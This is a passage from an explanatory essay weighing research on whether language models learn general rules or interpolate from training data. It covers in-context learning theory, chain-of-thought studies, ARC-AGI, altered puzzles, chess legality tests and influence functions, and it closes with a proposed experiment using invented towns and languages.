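Each informative example multiplies the odds in favour of languages by 18, so ten of them multiply the odds by more than three trillion. The model has then in effect selected a concept, although it still takes a weighted average.

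Real prompts are harder because they don't look like ordinary documents. In a biography, "German" might be followed by "physicist", but hardly ever by "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the model will still infer the right concept if each example provides more information about it than these odd transitions obscure. They also trained small networks on artificial documents. The networks learned from prompts much as the theory predicts, and were more accurate when the prompts had longer examples or more of them.

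The theory describes an ideal predictor that has learned the statistics of its training text exactly. It does not explain how a transformer would carry out the calculation, or why larger networks in the experiments learned better from prompts than smaller ones that predicted the training text equally well.

### Whether choosing is induction

Xie and colleagues assume that the model already has the right concept. Byrnes's doubt about the function x − 176 therefore applies here too, since the examples only pick out something the model could already represent. But a doctor who infers an illness from a patient's symptoms also chooses from illnesses she knows. Her conclusion goes beyond the symptoms, just as "Lima: Spanish" goes beyond the list. It seems reasonable to call both inferences induction, and to ask how large the range of possible conclusions is.

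Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, argue that training doesn't limit a model to a narrow range of fixed concepts, because people build text from reusable operations. (Michael Hahn is not the Hahn who wrote with Chater.) One document names the capital of a country, another converts square metres to square feet, and a third repeats one operation down a long list. A model that has learned these operations separately can account for a prompt by combining them in a way that did not appear in its training data.

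They prove a limit on how many mistakes an ideal predictor trained on such text makes on a prompt of this kind. The limit is proportional to R + D, where D is the number of building blocks needed to describe the task and R is the extra complexity of repeating it down a list. If R doesn't grow with the length of the list, neither does the limit, so the share of wrong answers falls towards zero as the list gets longer. The small transformers they trained also combined skills that had never appeared together in the training text.

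The same theory explains why the predictor prefers simple rules. A list of countries and capitals also fits the rule "give the capital, then the largest city, then the capital again" if the capitals of the countries in between are also their largest cities. That rule takes more building blocks to describe, so it starts with a lower probability. This partly answers Goodman, whose "grue" takes longer to describe than "green" in a language that has a word for green. Goodman would reply that this depends on which words are basic; for a language model, the training text determines that.

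### One feature or overall resemblance

A model might also answer from its prompt by comparing the new case with the examples, without forming any rule. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, used a test that separates these possibilities. Each item has two features, and the model sees three of the four combinations. With invented labels, the test might look like this:

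| Item | Label |
|---|---|
| Red circle | dax |
| Red square | dax |
| Blue square | fep |
| Blue circle | ? |

The simplest rule is that colour decides the label, which makes the blue circle a "fep". A model that goes by overall resemblance should choose "fep" and "dax" about half the time each, because the blue circle shares its colour with the "fep" and its shape with one "dax". Chan and colleagues included a third label with its own examples to distinguish this even split from random guessing.

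They first trained small transformers on artificial items made of numbers. When the examples were in the training data and the network had to store them in its weights, it followed the one-feature rule completely. When the examples were in the prompt, it split its answers between the two labels, as expected if it was judging by resemblance. To get the network to learn from prompts, they had trained it on tasks that either strategy could solve, so this training didn't favour resemblance.

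A language model with 70 billion weights behaved differently, relying partly on the rule when given words for shapes and colours, even though the examples were only in the prompt. Because the model already favoured colour, Chan and colleagues compared its answers with those on a version of the test in which both features predicted the label equally well. Models with 7 billion and 1 billion weights followed the rule less, and the smallest hardly at all. Making the artificial networks larger did not increase their use of the rule, but training them on prompts that required it did. Chan and colleagues suggest that ordinary language contains many patterns that depend on one feature and ignore the rest, and that only large models learn to generalize in this way.

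In this test, "rule" means using one feature and ignoring the other. Hahn's objection about the fruit applies, because a learner that compared the blue circle only with remembered items of a similar colour would also answer "fep". The finding about weights also does not extend to harder tasks. The transformers that Hu and colleagues trained on addition also had the sums in their weights, but failed where neighbouring sums were missing.

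### Four ideal predictors

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two mechanisms in the same kind of network, one for recognising familiar sources and one for learning new ones. They used Markov chains, which move at random from one state to another with probabilities that depend only on the current state. They first drew a number of tables of these probabilities, each for ten states, and then trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences generated from the tables.

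Four ideal predictors served as standards of comparison. Two of them memorise the training tables, work out from the prompt which table produced it, and use that table. The other two know none of the tables and rely on counts from the prompt. In each pair, one predictor looks only at how often each state occurs, and the other at which states follow which:

| | Uses single states | Uses pairs of states |
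|---|---|---|
| Memorises | Finds the training table whose overall frequencies fit best | Finds the training table whose transitions fit best |
| Generalises | Predicts each state as often as it has occurred so far | Predicts whatever has followed the current state so far |

The sequence A B B A B B A has three As and four Bs, so the generalising predictor that uses single states gives B a probability of about 57% of coming next. The one that uses pairs gives B a much higher probability, because B followed both earlier As.

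Gibson and colleagues compared the network's output with all four predictors throughout training and examined what its attention mechanism did. With few tables, the network ended up memorising them. With many, it switched abruptly to the generalising method that uses pairs. In between, it generalised for a while and then drifted into memorising, which is the reverse of grokking. This generalising period lasted longer when there were more tables. They extrapolate from this trend and think that above a certain number of tables the network would never go back to memorising, because it could no longer store and retrieve them all reliably.

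The memorising predictors infer which familiar source lies behind the prompt, in the way Xie and colleagues describe, and they need a shorter prompt than the generalising ones to predict well. This method works on sequences the network has never seen, so it isn't plain lookup, but it goes wrong on tables that weren't in training. The generalising network can handle any table because it searches the prompt for earlier occurrences of the current state and combines what came after them. This mechanism is called an induction head. It is a correct general procedure for Markov chains, even though each use of it looks up similar cases in the prompt.

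### Models that change their answers during training

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of models whose developers, unusually, released versions saved during training. In one test, the prompt reverses the usual labels, marking "a great movie" as negative and "terrible film" as positive, and the model then has to label "a smile on your face". A model that follows the prompt's rule should answer "negative", while one that uses the labels' usual meanings will answer "positive".

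Saved versions of the same model went back and forth between these answers. On film reviews, small models always kept the usual labels, while large ones often followed the prompt. Accuracy on ordinary tests with the usual labels remained steady, so this was not a general loss of ability.

The sharpest swing in accuracy came from a different test. The prompt gives three sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, and then asks for 68 − 60. The 32-billion-weight OLMo3 model got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. When it failed, it tended to continue the count and answer 4.

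Wen and colleagues compare such answers to a parrot's, but the rule "add one to the last answer" also fits all three examples, and a model that answers 4 has inferred it from the prompt. As with Goodman's emeralds, the examples don't determine which rule to prefer. The swings show that which rule a model follows can change quickly while both abilities remain in the network. Wen and colleagues suggest that circuits for the two rules compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training text influences which one dominates.

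A model that switched from copying to reasoning on one set of questions did not necessarily switch on another. Fine-tuning results were also inconsistent. When Wen and colleagues repeated the tests in which a model must define a hidden function or name a hidden city, success depended on which saved version of the model they fine-tuned. A failure in one version is therefore weak evidence that the model as a whole can't infer rules.

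### New rules, several steps ahead

In the label test, the model already knew both possible tasks. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) instead tests models only on rules that were absent from training. It uses cellular automata, the rows of cells that Krishnan also studied, with 20 cells per row, each containing 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its current value and those of the two cells on each side. These five cells can form 2⁵ = 32 patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible rules. The model is given ten successive rows and has to predict a later one.

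A four-layer transformer predicted the next row with 95% accuracy. The training and test rules did not overlap, so it must have learned a procedure for handling unfamiliar rules. Accuracy fell to 40% when it had to predict two rows ahead, and to below 25% for three or four rows ahead.

The first step is much easier because the network can find an earlier copy of the same five-cell pattern in the prompt and repeat the value that came next, much as an induction head does. Ten rows contain up to 9 × 20 = 180 examples of a pattern and the value it produced, which is usually enough to cover most of the 32 possible patterns. Two rows ahead, a cell depends on nine cells, with 512 possible patterns, and the prompt contains at most 160 examples. Four rows ahead, there are 131,072 patterns and at most 120 examples. Matching whole patterns no longer works, so the network has to calculate the rows in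 between.

Adding layers improved accuracy three rows ahead until the network had about 12, but accuracy four rows ahead remained poor even with 16. Widening the layers made little difference. When the researchers trained the four-layer network to write out each row before predicting the next, it predicted up to four rows ahead with more than 90% accuracy. A network that could write intermediate text but received rewards only for its final answer learned to predict three rows ahead.

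The researchers also gave language models a simpler version in words, about seven friends who raise or lower their hands according to what their neighbours did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, got about 72% right one round ahead and 69% four rounds ahead. Its accuracy barely fell over the extra rounds, perhaps because it wrote out its reasoning. Most of its errors therefore probably came from inferring the rule rather than applying it. No model, including Gemini, reached 10% when there were 20 friends and each hand depended on a wider group of neighbours. All of these models are now well behind the best, so the scores are of little use for judging current ones.

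### Why written steps help

Writing out steps can improve a model's answer even though it gives the model no new information about the world. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) attributes the improvement to how training text is arranged. An encyclopedia article about France names its capital, and the article about Paris describes the city's climate, but few texts describe the climate of "the capital of France" in those words. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can link France to Paris and Paris to its climate, two connections it knows well.

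If A is the starting fact, C the conclusion and B the step between them, the calculation is

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) · P(B | A)

where the sum covers all the possible values of B. This is valid if A tells us nothing more about C once we know B. For Karim, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.95 that Osaka is in Japan and 0.95 that somebody in Japan speaks Japanese, and 0.01 that somebody elsewhere does. The probability of Japanese is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.90. A model that has never seen Osaka together with a language, and answers directly, may fall back on how common Japanese is in general.

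Prystawski and colleagues trained transformers on artificial worlds of 100 variables, each either 0 or 1. Each training sample included only a small group of variables that influenced one another, and some pairs never appeared together. When a model had to estimate one member of such a pair from the other, its estimate was much more accurate if it first generated values for other variables. The model chose these variables itself, and they usually connected the pair. Generating values for irrelevant variables that the researchers picked did not help.

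The benefit of writing out steps depended on the training data. Steps made little difference when each sample showed almost all the variables. When samples grouped variables that had little influence on each other, the model never learned reliable connections to chain together. For pairs of variables that had appeared together in small groups, direct answers were already almost perfect.

This explains how a model can reach a conclusion that no co-occurrence in its training text supports, even though each step relies only on co-occurrences. Writing out the steps also avoids the difficulty with layers in silent two-hop reasoning, because once the model has written "Japan", the word is part of its input and even the earliest layers can use it to find the language. But the model could still be moving from one association to the next. Prystawski and colleagues studied particular facts and left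 open how a model might reason with abstract principles, such as a general statement about cities and languages.

### The mirage dispute

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that written steps mostly reproduce patterns from training. They trained models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes out the intermediate string.

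A model got everything right on the combinations it had practised. Zhao and colleagues then trained a model on three of the four combinations, leaving out the one that moves the first letter to the end twice. When tested on that combination, this model wrote the intermediate string correctly every time but gave the right final answer in 0.01% of cases. The researchers say it followed the most similar combination it knew. For APPLE, this could mean writing PPLEA correctly and then shifting the letters along the alphabet, which gives CCYRN instead of PLEAP.

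In another test, the model had practised two operations in one order and was then asked to do them in reverse. Its final answers were all right, but its intermediate strings were all wrong. The order doesn't affect the result, so the model could keep to its practised order and still get the right answer. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters. Zhao and colleagues found similar weaknesses in models of many sizes, and in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B after fine-tuning.

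They also offer a theorem, which limits the error on new problems:

test error ≤ training error + 2B · Δ + a term that shrinks with more data

B is the largest possible loss on a problem, and Δ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the new problems differ from the training problems. The formula only gives an upper limit on the loss, so it can't show that a model will fail when Δ is large. A model that had learned the exact rule would have no error at any Δ and would still be within the limit. Once Δ passes 0.5, the limit is higher than B and adds no information. The evidence for a mirage therefore has to come from the experiments.

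Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They prove that a model can solve a chain of steps it has never seen as a whole if it has learned each step well. The final answer can go wrong only if some step does, so a model that gets each step wrong 1% of the time will fail on a chain of ten steps at most 10% of the time. Their formula adds up errors across steps in the same way, but it measures error by loss and includes a factor for the length of each step. In their experiments, models trained on written steps could handle longer chains and new combinations, as long as they wrote down the current state of the problem at each step.

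These results are compatible if a step counts as familiar only when training covered the situations in which the model will have to take it, as the theorem requires. Zhao and colleagues' model had practised moving the first letter to the end, but never twice in a row. The second move would look familiar to a person, but it was apparently a new situation for the model. GPT-2 had a similar gap when it wrote out column addition without having seen 4 + 4 + 1.

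The failure shows that the model had not learned the two operations as separate rules, since a person who knows both can do them in any order. But training on only three combinations gave it little pressure to separate them. In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, too, a network memorised when it had few tables and generalised when it had many. Zhao and colleagues also found that adding examples equal to around 0.015% of the fine-tuning data was enough for their models to learn new combinations quickly. They take this as further evidence that the models depend on similar training cases, but it could equally mean that the models already had most of what they needed. Training on dozens or hundreds of operations would be a fairer test of whether such models learn to combine them.

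### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests so that stored knowledge would help little. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling in each closed shape. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid, and the rule differs from puzzle to puzzle.

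In Chollet's interpolation view, a language model can only fetch and blend small programs it has stored, and none of them matches a puzzle with a new rule. So he expected larger models of the same kind to keep failing, and for years they did. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model for much of 2024, solved about 5% of the first version of the puzzle set.

In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, scored 75.7% after training on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, and that GPT-4 could not have matched it with any amount of computing power. OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked, but he guessed that it searches through possible chains of thought, each of which works like a program in ordinary language. He still thought that a language model alone fetches stored programs,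 but he accepted that a system built around one could combine them into new programs while working on a problem.

According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, o3 scored only 3.0% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, scored 92.5%. The later score strongly suggests that language models can handle rules that are new to them. A model that blended the answers of similar puzzles would rarely get every cell of a grid right, because puzzles that look alike can have quite different rules.

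The score is weaker evidence about how the models do it. Developers can train on public puzzles and on thousands more that they generate, so the format and basic ideas, such as symmetry and counting, may be very familiar even when a particular rule is new. A model would then be combining known operations, as Hahn and Goyal describe. That is still a way of finding new rules, and people presumably solve the puzzles similarly, but it doesn't show that a model could handle a rule built from unfamiliar ideas. A correct grid also doesn't show which rule the model used. Several rules may fit the examples and give the same answer on the test grid, so the model may have found one that the designer didn't intend.

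ARC-AGI-3 replaces the pairs of grids with small games that have no instructions. The player must try moves to learn what they do and what counts as winning, so it must choose its own evidence as well as find a rule that fits. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. A single score doesn't distinguish between the reasons a model could lose points, which include not finding the rules, or finding them and then planning badly or losing track of earlier moves.

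## Experiments that separate a rule from interpolation

A correct answer to a new puzzle doesn't show how the model found it. We learn more from questions on which lookup, interpolation, association and a rule would give different results:

| Test | Lookup | Interpolation | Association | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | Fails unless that wording is stored | Gets worse as the wording gets less familiar | Little change if the key words remain | Little change |
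| Ask about a case far from training | A guess | Gets worse with distance | Right only if a chain of known links leads to the answer | Right, apart from slips |
| Rename the symbols | Fails | Fails unless the model treats the new symbols like the old ones | Fails until new links form | Right, if the model can read the new symbols |
| Ask about an exception | Right only if stored | Right if training included similar exceptions | Wrong | Right if the rule includes the exception |
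| Pair facts that are unrelated | Doesn't extend the pairing | Extends it to similar cases | Extends it | Doesn't extend it, if the model knows the facts are unrelated |
| Ask for the rule in words | Only if a statement of it is stored | Only if a statement of it is stored | Names the linked ideas at best | Often possible, but not guaranteed |

These predictions hold only if the experimenter changes one thing at a time, which is difficult. For example, removing a square of sums from the addition table tests distant cases only if the network treats sums with similar numbers as similar. The other tests have confounds too.

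### Altered problems

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver works out who is which. Suppose Otto says, "We are both knaves," and Ida says, "Otto is a knave." Otto can't be a knight, because a knight wouldn't call himself a knave. So Otto is a knave and his statement is false. Since they are not both knaves, Ida is a knight.

In a second version of the puzzle, Otto instead says, "One of us is a knight and the other is a knave." If he were lying, Ida would be a knave too, but then her statement about him would be true. So Otto is a knight and Ida is a knave. The two puzzles look alike and require the same kind of reasoning, but repeating the old answer gets both roles wrong.

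Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, wrote software that generates such puzzles for two to eight people, changes part of one, and works out the new answer. (Chulin Xie is not the Xie who explained in-context learning as Bayesian inference.) They used it to calculate a memorisation score:

score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Consistency is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, but only 45 of those 90 after the change, its consistency is 0.5 and its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45.

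A model that makes random mistakes will also score above zero, even if it has memorised nothing. If it solves a share p of all puzzles, changed or not, its score will be about p × (1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 0.3 on new three-person puzzles, which is only modest evidence that it had memorised something. Fine-tuned models scored about 0.5 on the eight-person puzzles they had trained on, which is too high for random mistakes to explain.

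But the same models got better at new puzzles as they memorised the old ones. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, giving it the answers without any reasoning. It then solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Guessing every role would solve 1 in 256. Training on puzzles of one size generally helped with other sizes too, which lookup can't explain.

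In another experiment, every training answer had at least one role wrong. Llama 3 8B still improved on new puzzles, and Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the roles that remained right. However, if a five-person answer was equally likely to have one, two, three, four or five wrong roles, only 40% of the roles were right on average, less than the 50% expected from random guessing. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to answer in the expected format. GPT-4o mini did not improve when all the answers to five-person puzzles were wrong, but it did improve when at most half of them were wrong.

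The main confound is that an altered problem may be harder for reasons unrelated to memorisation. When the puzzle said that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, fine-tuned models got almost nothing right. They may have followed the logic correctly but kept reading "knight" to mean a truth-teller. Success is also ambiguous. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a model that solves 52% of the puzzles may have learned a shortcut that works only for some of them.

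Earlier studies altered whole tasks. Xie and colleagues cite eleven "counterfactual" tasks from Wu and colleagues, such as arithmetic in base 9 and a version of Python that counts list positions from 1. Models did much worse on these than on the usual versions. Xie and colleagues also cite studies in which models shifted letters along the alphabet more accurately by 13 places than by other numbers, probably because people often use that shift in online forums. A model that applied the rule perfectly would be equally accurate for any shift, so practice clearly matters. But even people who know a rule make fewer mistakes on tasks they have practised.

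Xie and colleagues looked inside the network for a sign of which method it was using. They trained a classifier on the internal state of the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict which of the puzzles it had solved the model would still solve after a change. Given one puzzle the model would still solve and one it wouldn't, the classifier told them apart about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

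Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtracted a model's average internal state on memory questions from its average on reasoning questions to get a direction. The position of a new question's internal state along this direction correlated with GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning the question needed, at 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. Shifting the state along the direction also improved the models' answers. They interpret the direction as a switch between reasoning and memory. But a model could recognise that a question is mathematical and still answer it by blending similar cases, so the direction may only reflect the type of question.

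### Addition with letters

If a model has a general rule for addition, it should be able to add using symbols other than the usual digits. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, replaced the digits 0 to 9 with the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c, so 47 + 38 = 85 becomes hy + ir = rv.

Their summary says that models got between 73.8% and 99.8% of ordinary sums right, but at most 7.5% of the sums with letters. Their full results are less extreme:

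| Model | Ordinary digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 94.9% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 99.2% | 56.0% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns instead of applying a rule. However, the prompt gave the sum of every pair of letters, instructions for carrying and two worked examples, so the test mainly measured whether a model could follow a written procedure in an unfamiliar notation.

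The numbers had up to 20 digits, so even a model that followed the procedure would fail often if it sometimes slipped. In one of Yan and colleagues' experiments, the scores of Qwen2.5-7B are close to what we would expect if it got each column right 75% of the time, whatever the length of the sum:

| Digits in each number | Measured accuracy | Expected with 75% per column |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 55% | 58% |
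| 4–6 | 24% | 24% |
| 7–9 | 9% | 10% |
| 10–12 | 4% | 4% |
| 13–16 | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 18–20 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

This looks more like an unreliable column procedure than a blend of similar sums. But in another of their experiments, the same model scored 29% on the shortest sums and less than 0.1% on four- to six-digit sums, which doesn't fit a constant error rate. The pattern may depend on the details of the prompt.

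The models may also have had trouble reading the letters, since a string such as "dcce" may not reach them as four separate tokens. To find out, researchers could test a model separately on translating the letters into digits, adding the digits and translating the result back. If it does each step well on its own, it can read the symbols and has the rule, but has trouble using them together.

Fine-tuning didn't resolve this. After training on ordinary sums, Qwen2.5-7B got 97.2% of them right but none of the sums with letters. After training on sums with letters, it got 30.7% of them right but none of the ordinary sums, although it had got 83% of those right before. The model may have started giving its answers in letters, since it seems unlikely that it had lost the ability to add.

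Models trained to reason at length did better. Llama 3.1 8B got 0.6% of the sums with letters right, while a version trained on the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1, got 11.0%. The same kind of training raised the 70-billion-weight Llama's score from 4.0% to 27.2%. This suggests that much of the difficulty was carrying out the steps reliably. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the models tested, at 56%, but it dates from 2025, so current models may do better.

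Yan and colleagues also found that models often got A + B right but B + A wrong, and took this as evidence against a rule. Random mistakes would have the same effect. Qwen2.5-7B got 83% of ordinary sums right overall, so if its mistakes were independent, it would get A + B right and B + A wrong in about 14% of pairs (0.83 × 0.17). The measured figure was 15%, though under slightly different settings. These failures are about as common as one would expect from the model's overall error rate, so they add little evidence about how it calculates.

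### Unfamiliar chess positions

The rules of chess are the same in every position, so a player who knows them should make legal moves even on a board that no real game would produce. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested language models on three sets of 500 positions. The first set contained familiar positions, each of which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. The researchers created the second, less familiar set by playing ten random moves on each side. For the third set, they scattered the kings and up to ten other pieces per side across the board.

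The share of illegal moves rose sharply as the positions became less familiar:

| Model | Familiar positions | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

(The GPT-5 figures are for moves written as a starting square and a target square, and the others are for standard chess notation. Gemini and Claude also used as little reasoning as their settings allowed.)

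Part of Claude's failure came from the limit on answer length, which it reached in 40% of the scattered positions, usually without having named a legal move. Excluding those answers lowers its rate of illegal moves to 54.3%, although the excluded positions may not be typical of the rest.

Check is a more important confound, because the player to move was in check in 54% of the scattered positions but only 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check must get out of it, so many moves that would normally be legal are not. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made an illegal move in 21.9% of the scattered positions with check and only 0.9% of those without. It seems to have applied the rules for how pieces move correctly in almost every position, but often failed to apply the extra condition that check imposes. This is overgeneralisation, like applying the rule about Parisians to Ana.

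Even when GPT-4o was not in check, its rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% with scattered pieces, so check does not explain the whole pattern. Unfamiliarity seems to matter too for models that reason little before answering, although the boards also differ in the number and arrangement of pieces.

Pleiss and colleagues suggest that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because each additional token of reasoning brought a smaller relative improvement on unfamiliar boards. But more reasoning cut GPT-5's rate of illegal moves from 65% to 12.4% on the least familiar boards, where memorised positions should have been least useful. That is hard to reconcile with their explanation.

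Nobody outside the companies knows exactly which positions these models had seen. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, avoided this problem by training their own chess network, with 270 million weights, on about half a billion positions. They removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. On the kinds of boards they had removed, at least 97% of the network's moves were legal. Even on boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% were legal.

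The network's choice of moves generalized much less well than its knowledge of how the pieces move. It picked a strong chess engine's preferred move in 56.3% of ordinary test positions but only 2.0% of unusual positions full of knights.

These results show that a transformer can learn rules of movement that extend beyond its training positions. They don't contradict the results for general language models, because Mészáros and colleagues' network only chose chess moves. The boards full of knights were also easier in some ways, because Black had only a king, which can't give check, and White's many knights gave it many legal moves.

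### Tracing answers to training documents

We can also start from a model's answer and look for the documents in its training text that led to it. The most direct method would be to remove a document, train the model again and see whether the answer becomes less likely. This would cost far too much for a large model, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L

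∇f is the rate at which the log-probability of the answer changes with each weight, and ∇L is the same rate for the loss on the document. H measures the curvature of the loss over the whole training text. The formula resembles Domingos's comparison of two cases, but it also accounts for how strongly the rest of the training text constrains each weight.

Suppose a network has two weights. A small increase in the first raises the log-probability of the answer at a rate of 3 and reduces the loss on the document at a rate of 2. For the second, both rates are 1. If the curvature is 1 for the first weight and 4 for the second, and the weights don't interact, the influence is 3 × 2 ÷ 1 + 1 × 1 ÷ 4 = 6.25. The second weight contributes only 0.25, partly because its higher curvature means that changing it would increase the loss on other documents more.

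In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two models made by Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They scored how much each of 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens in total) influenced each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic, simple equations and finding the slope of a line between two points.

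For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents included the answers to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps of 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in sampled documents outside the top 500, so the answers weren't simply missing from the sample.

Mathematical questions of the same type also shared influential documents. For example, a document that helped a model calculate one slope tended to help it calculate slopes with different numbers. Different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or as a formula.

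Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models draw on general procedures rather than retrieve the answers. This is good evidence against lookup but not against interpolation, because a model that blends worked examples would also depend on documents that apply the same method to other numbers. Some of the overlap between questions also seems to come from the format of the steps. Wording alone can't explain the overlap, though, because similar-looking control questions that required no reasoning mostly didn't show it.

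The sample contained only part of the training text, so Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite could be true and the models may rely on rare documents outside the sample that contain the answers. They think this is unlikely for sums with such small numbers. But they also found that, in the larger model, the most influential documents accounted for a greater share of the total influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones. A general procedure learned from many sources might be expected to spread the influence more evenly.

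The estimates can also be wrong. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate in larger networks. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a document may score highly because of a feature that occurs alongside the one of interest. A biography of a Parisian might influence the answer about Raul because it is about Paris, or just because it is a short biography. Ruis and colleagues checked their method on a fine-tuned model. Removing the most influential fine-tuning documents and retraining reduced the model's accuracy much more than removing the same number at random. But they could not repeat this check for pre-training.

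### When nobody knows the training data

Ruis and colleagues could search training documents because several of them worked at Cohere. Outsiders usually can't do this for a commercial model. This weakens every test of such a model, because a supposedly new question may have been in the training text, perhaps reworded or in another language. A drop in accuracy on altered questions could mean that the model reasons badly, or that it reasons equally well on both versions but scored higher on the originals because it had seen them before.

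Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for indirect signs of contamination in six models tested on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They searched the web for 513 of the questions and found substantial overlap, together with the correct answer, for 13.8% of them. A model could have seen those questions in training, but the search doesn't show that any model did.

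Reddy M and Karmakar also hid one of the wrong options and asked the models to reconstruct it. A model that has never seen the question should rarely reproduce the exact wording, although it may guess the missing option if the others are 10, 20 and 30. In another version, the models had to fill in a missing word from the question, which a good reader can often do from context. Reddy M and Karmakar compare the results with picking a word from the vocabulary at random, so their estimate that 72.5% of questions show signs of memorisation is probably too high.

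Some of their other numbers are hard to believe. In their rewording test, DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing among four options. They also estimated how much contamination raised the scores, rather than measuring it, by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4. The methods are useful for finding suspicious questions, but these figures don't show how much of a model's score comes from memory.

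Experiments with invented facts avoid most of these problems, although a model can still draw on similar tasks from its training, as it can with ARC-AGI puzzles.

### A test for Raul

Suppose a team wants to find out how a model would come to say that Raul speaks French. They choose a model whose pre-training text is public, so they can check that it doesn't contain the names they invent. They invent five countries, each with its own language and twelve towns. They fine-tune the model on text that gives each town's country and each country's language in several wordings.

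The text also describes 1,300 invented people. The team assigns their names at random, so that a name gives no clue to a person's language:

| People | What the training text includes | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| 150, three in each of 50 towns | Town, language and season of birth | Nothing, because these are the training examples |
| 850, the other residents of those towns | Town only | Nearby cases |
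| 200, living in the other 10 towns | Town only | Distant cases |
| 100 newcomers | Last week's move from a town in another country | Exceptions |

The training data does not include the language of anyone in the 10 held-out towns, two in each country. To answer correctly, the model has to infer the country from the town and the language from the country, without writing any steps and in wordings that did not occur in training.

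As a baseline, the team trains other copies of the model on the same text but shuffles the 150 languages among the 150 names. Each language is as common as before, but a person's town no longer predicts it. If these copies still do better than the 20% expected from guessing, they can't be inferring a person's language from the town's other residents. The copies may be using the facts about countries, or the test may be flawed.

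The team picks each resident's season of birth at random, which makes the pairing arbitrary. The three recorded residents of a town will therefore all share a season in about one town in 16, or roughly three of the 50. Unlike Huang and colleagues' records of programming languages, this text includes many towns whose residents were born in different seasons, so a model that extends a shared season to the neighbours is generalising from a coincidence.

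The team also asks a reversed question, in which the model has to choose which of two people lives in a given town, and a verbal question, in which it has to say whether knowing someone's town helps predict the season in which they were born.

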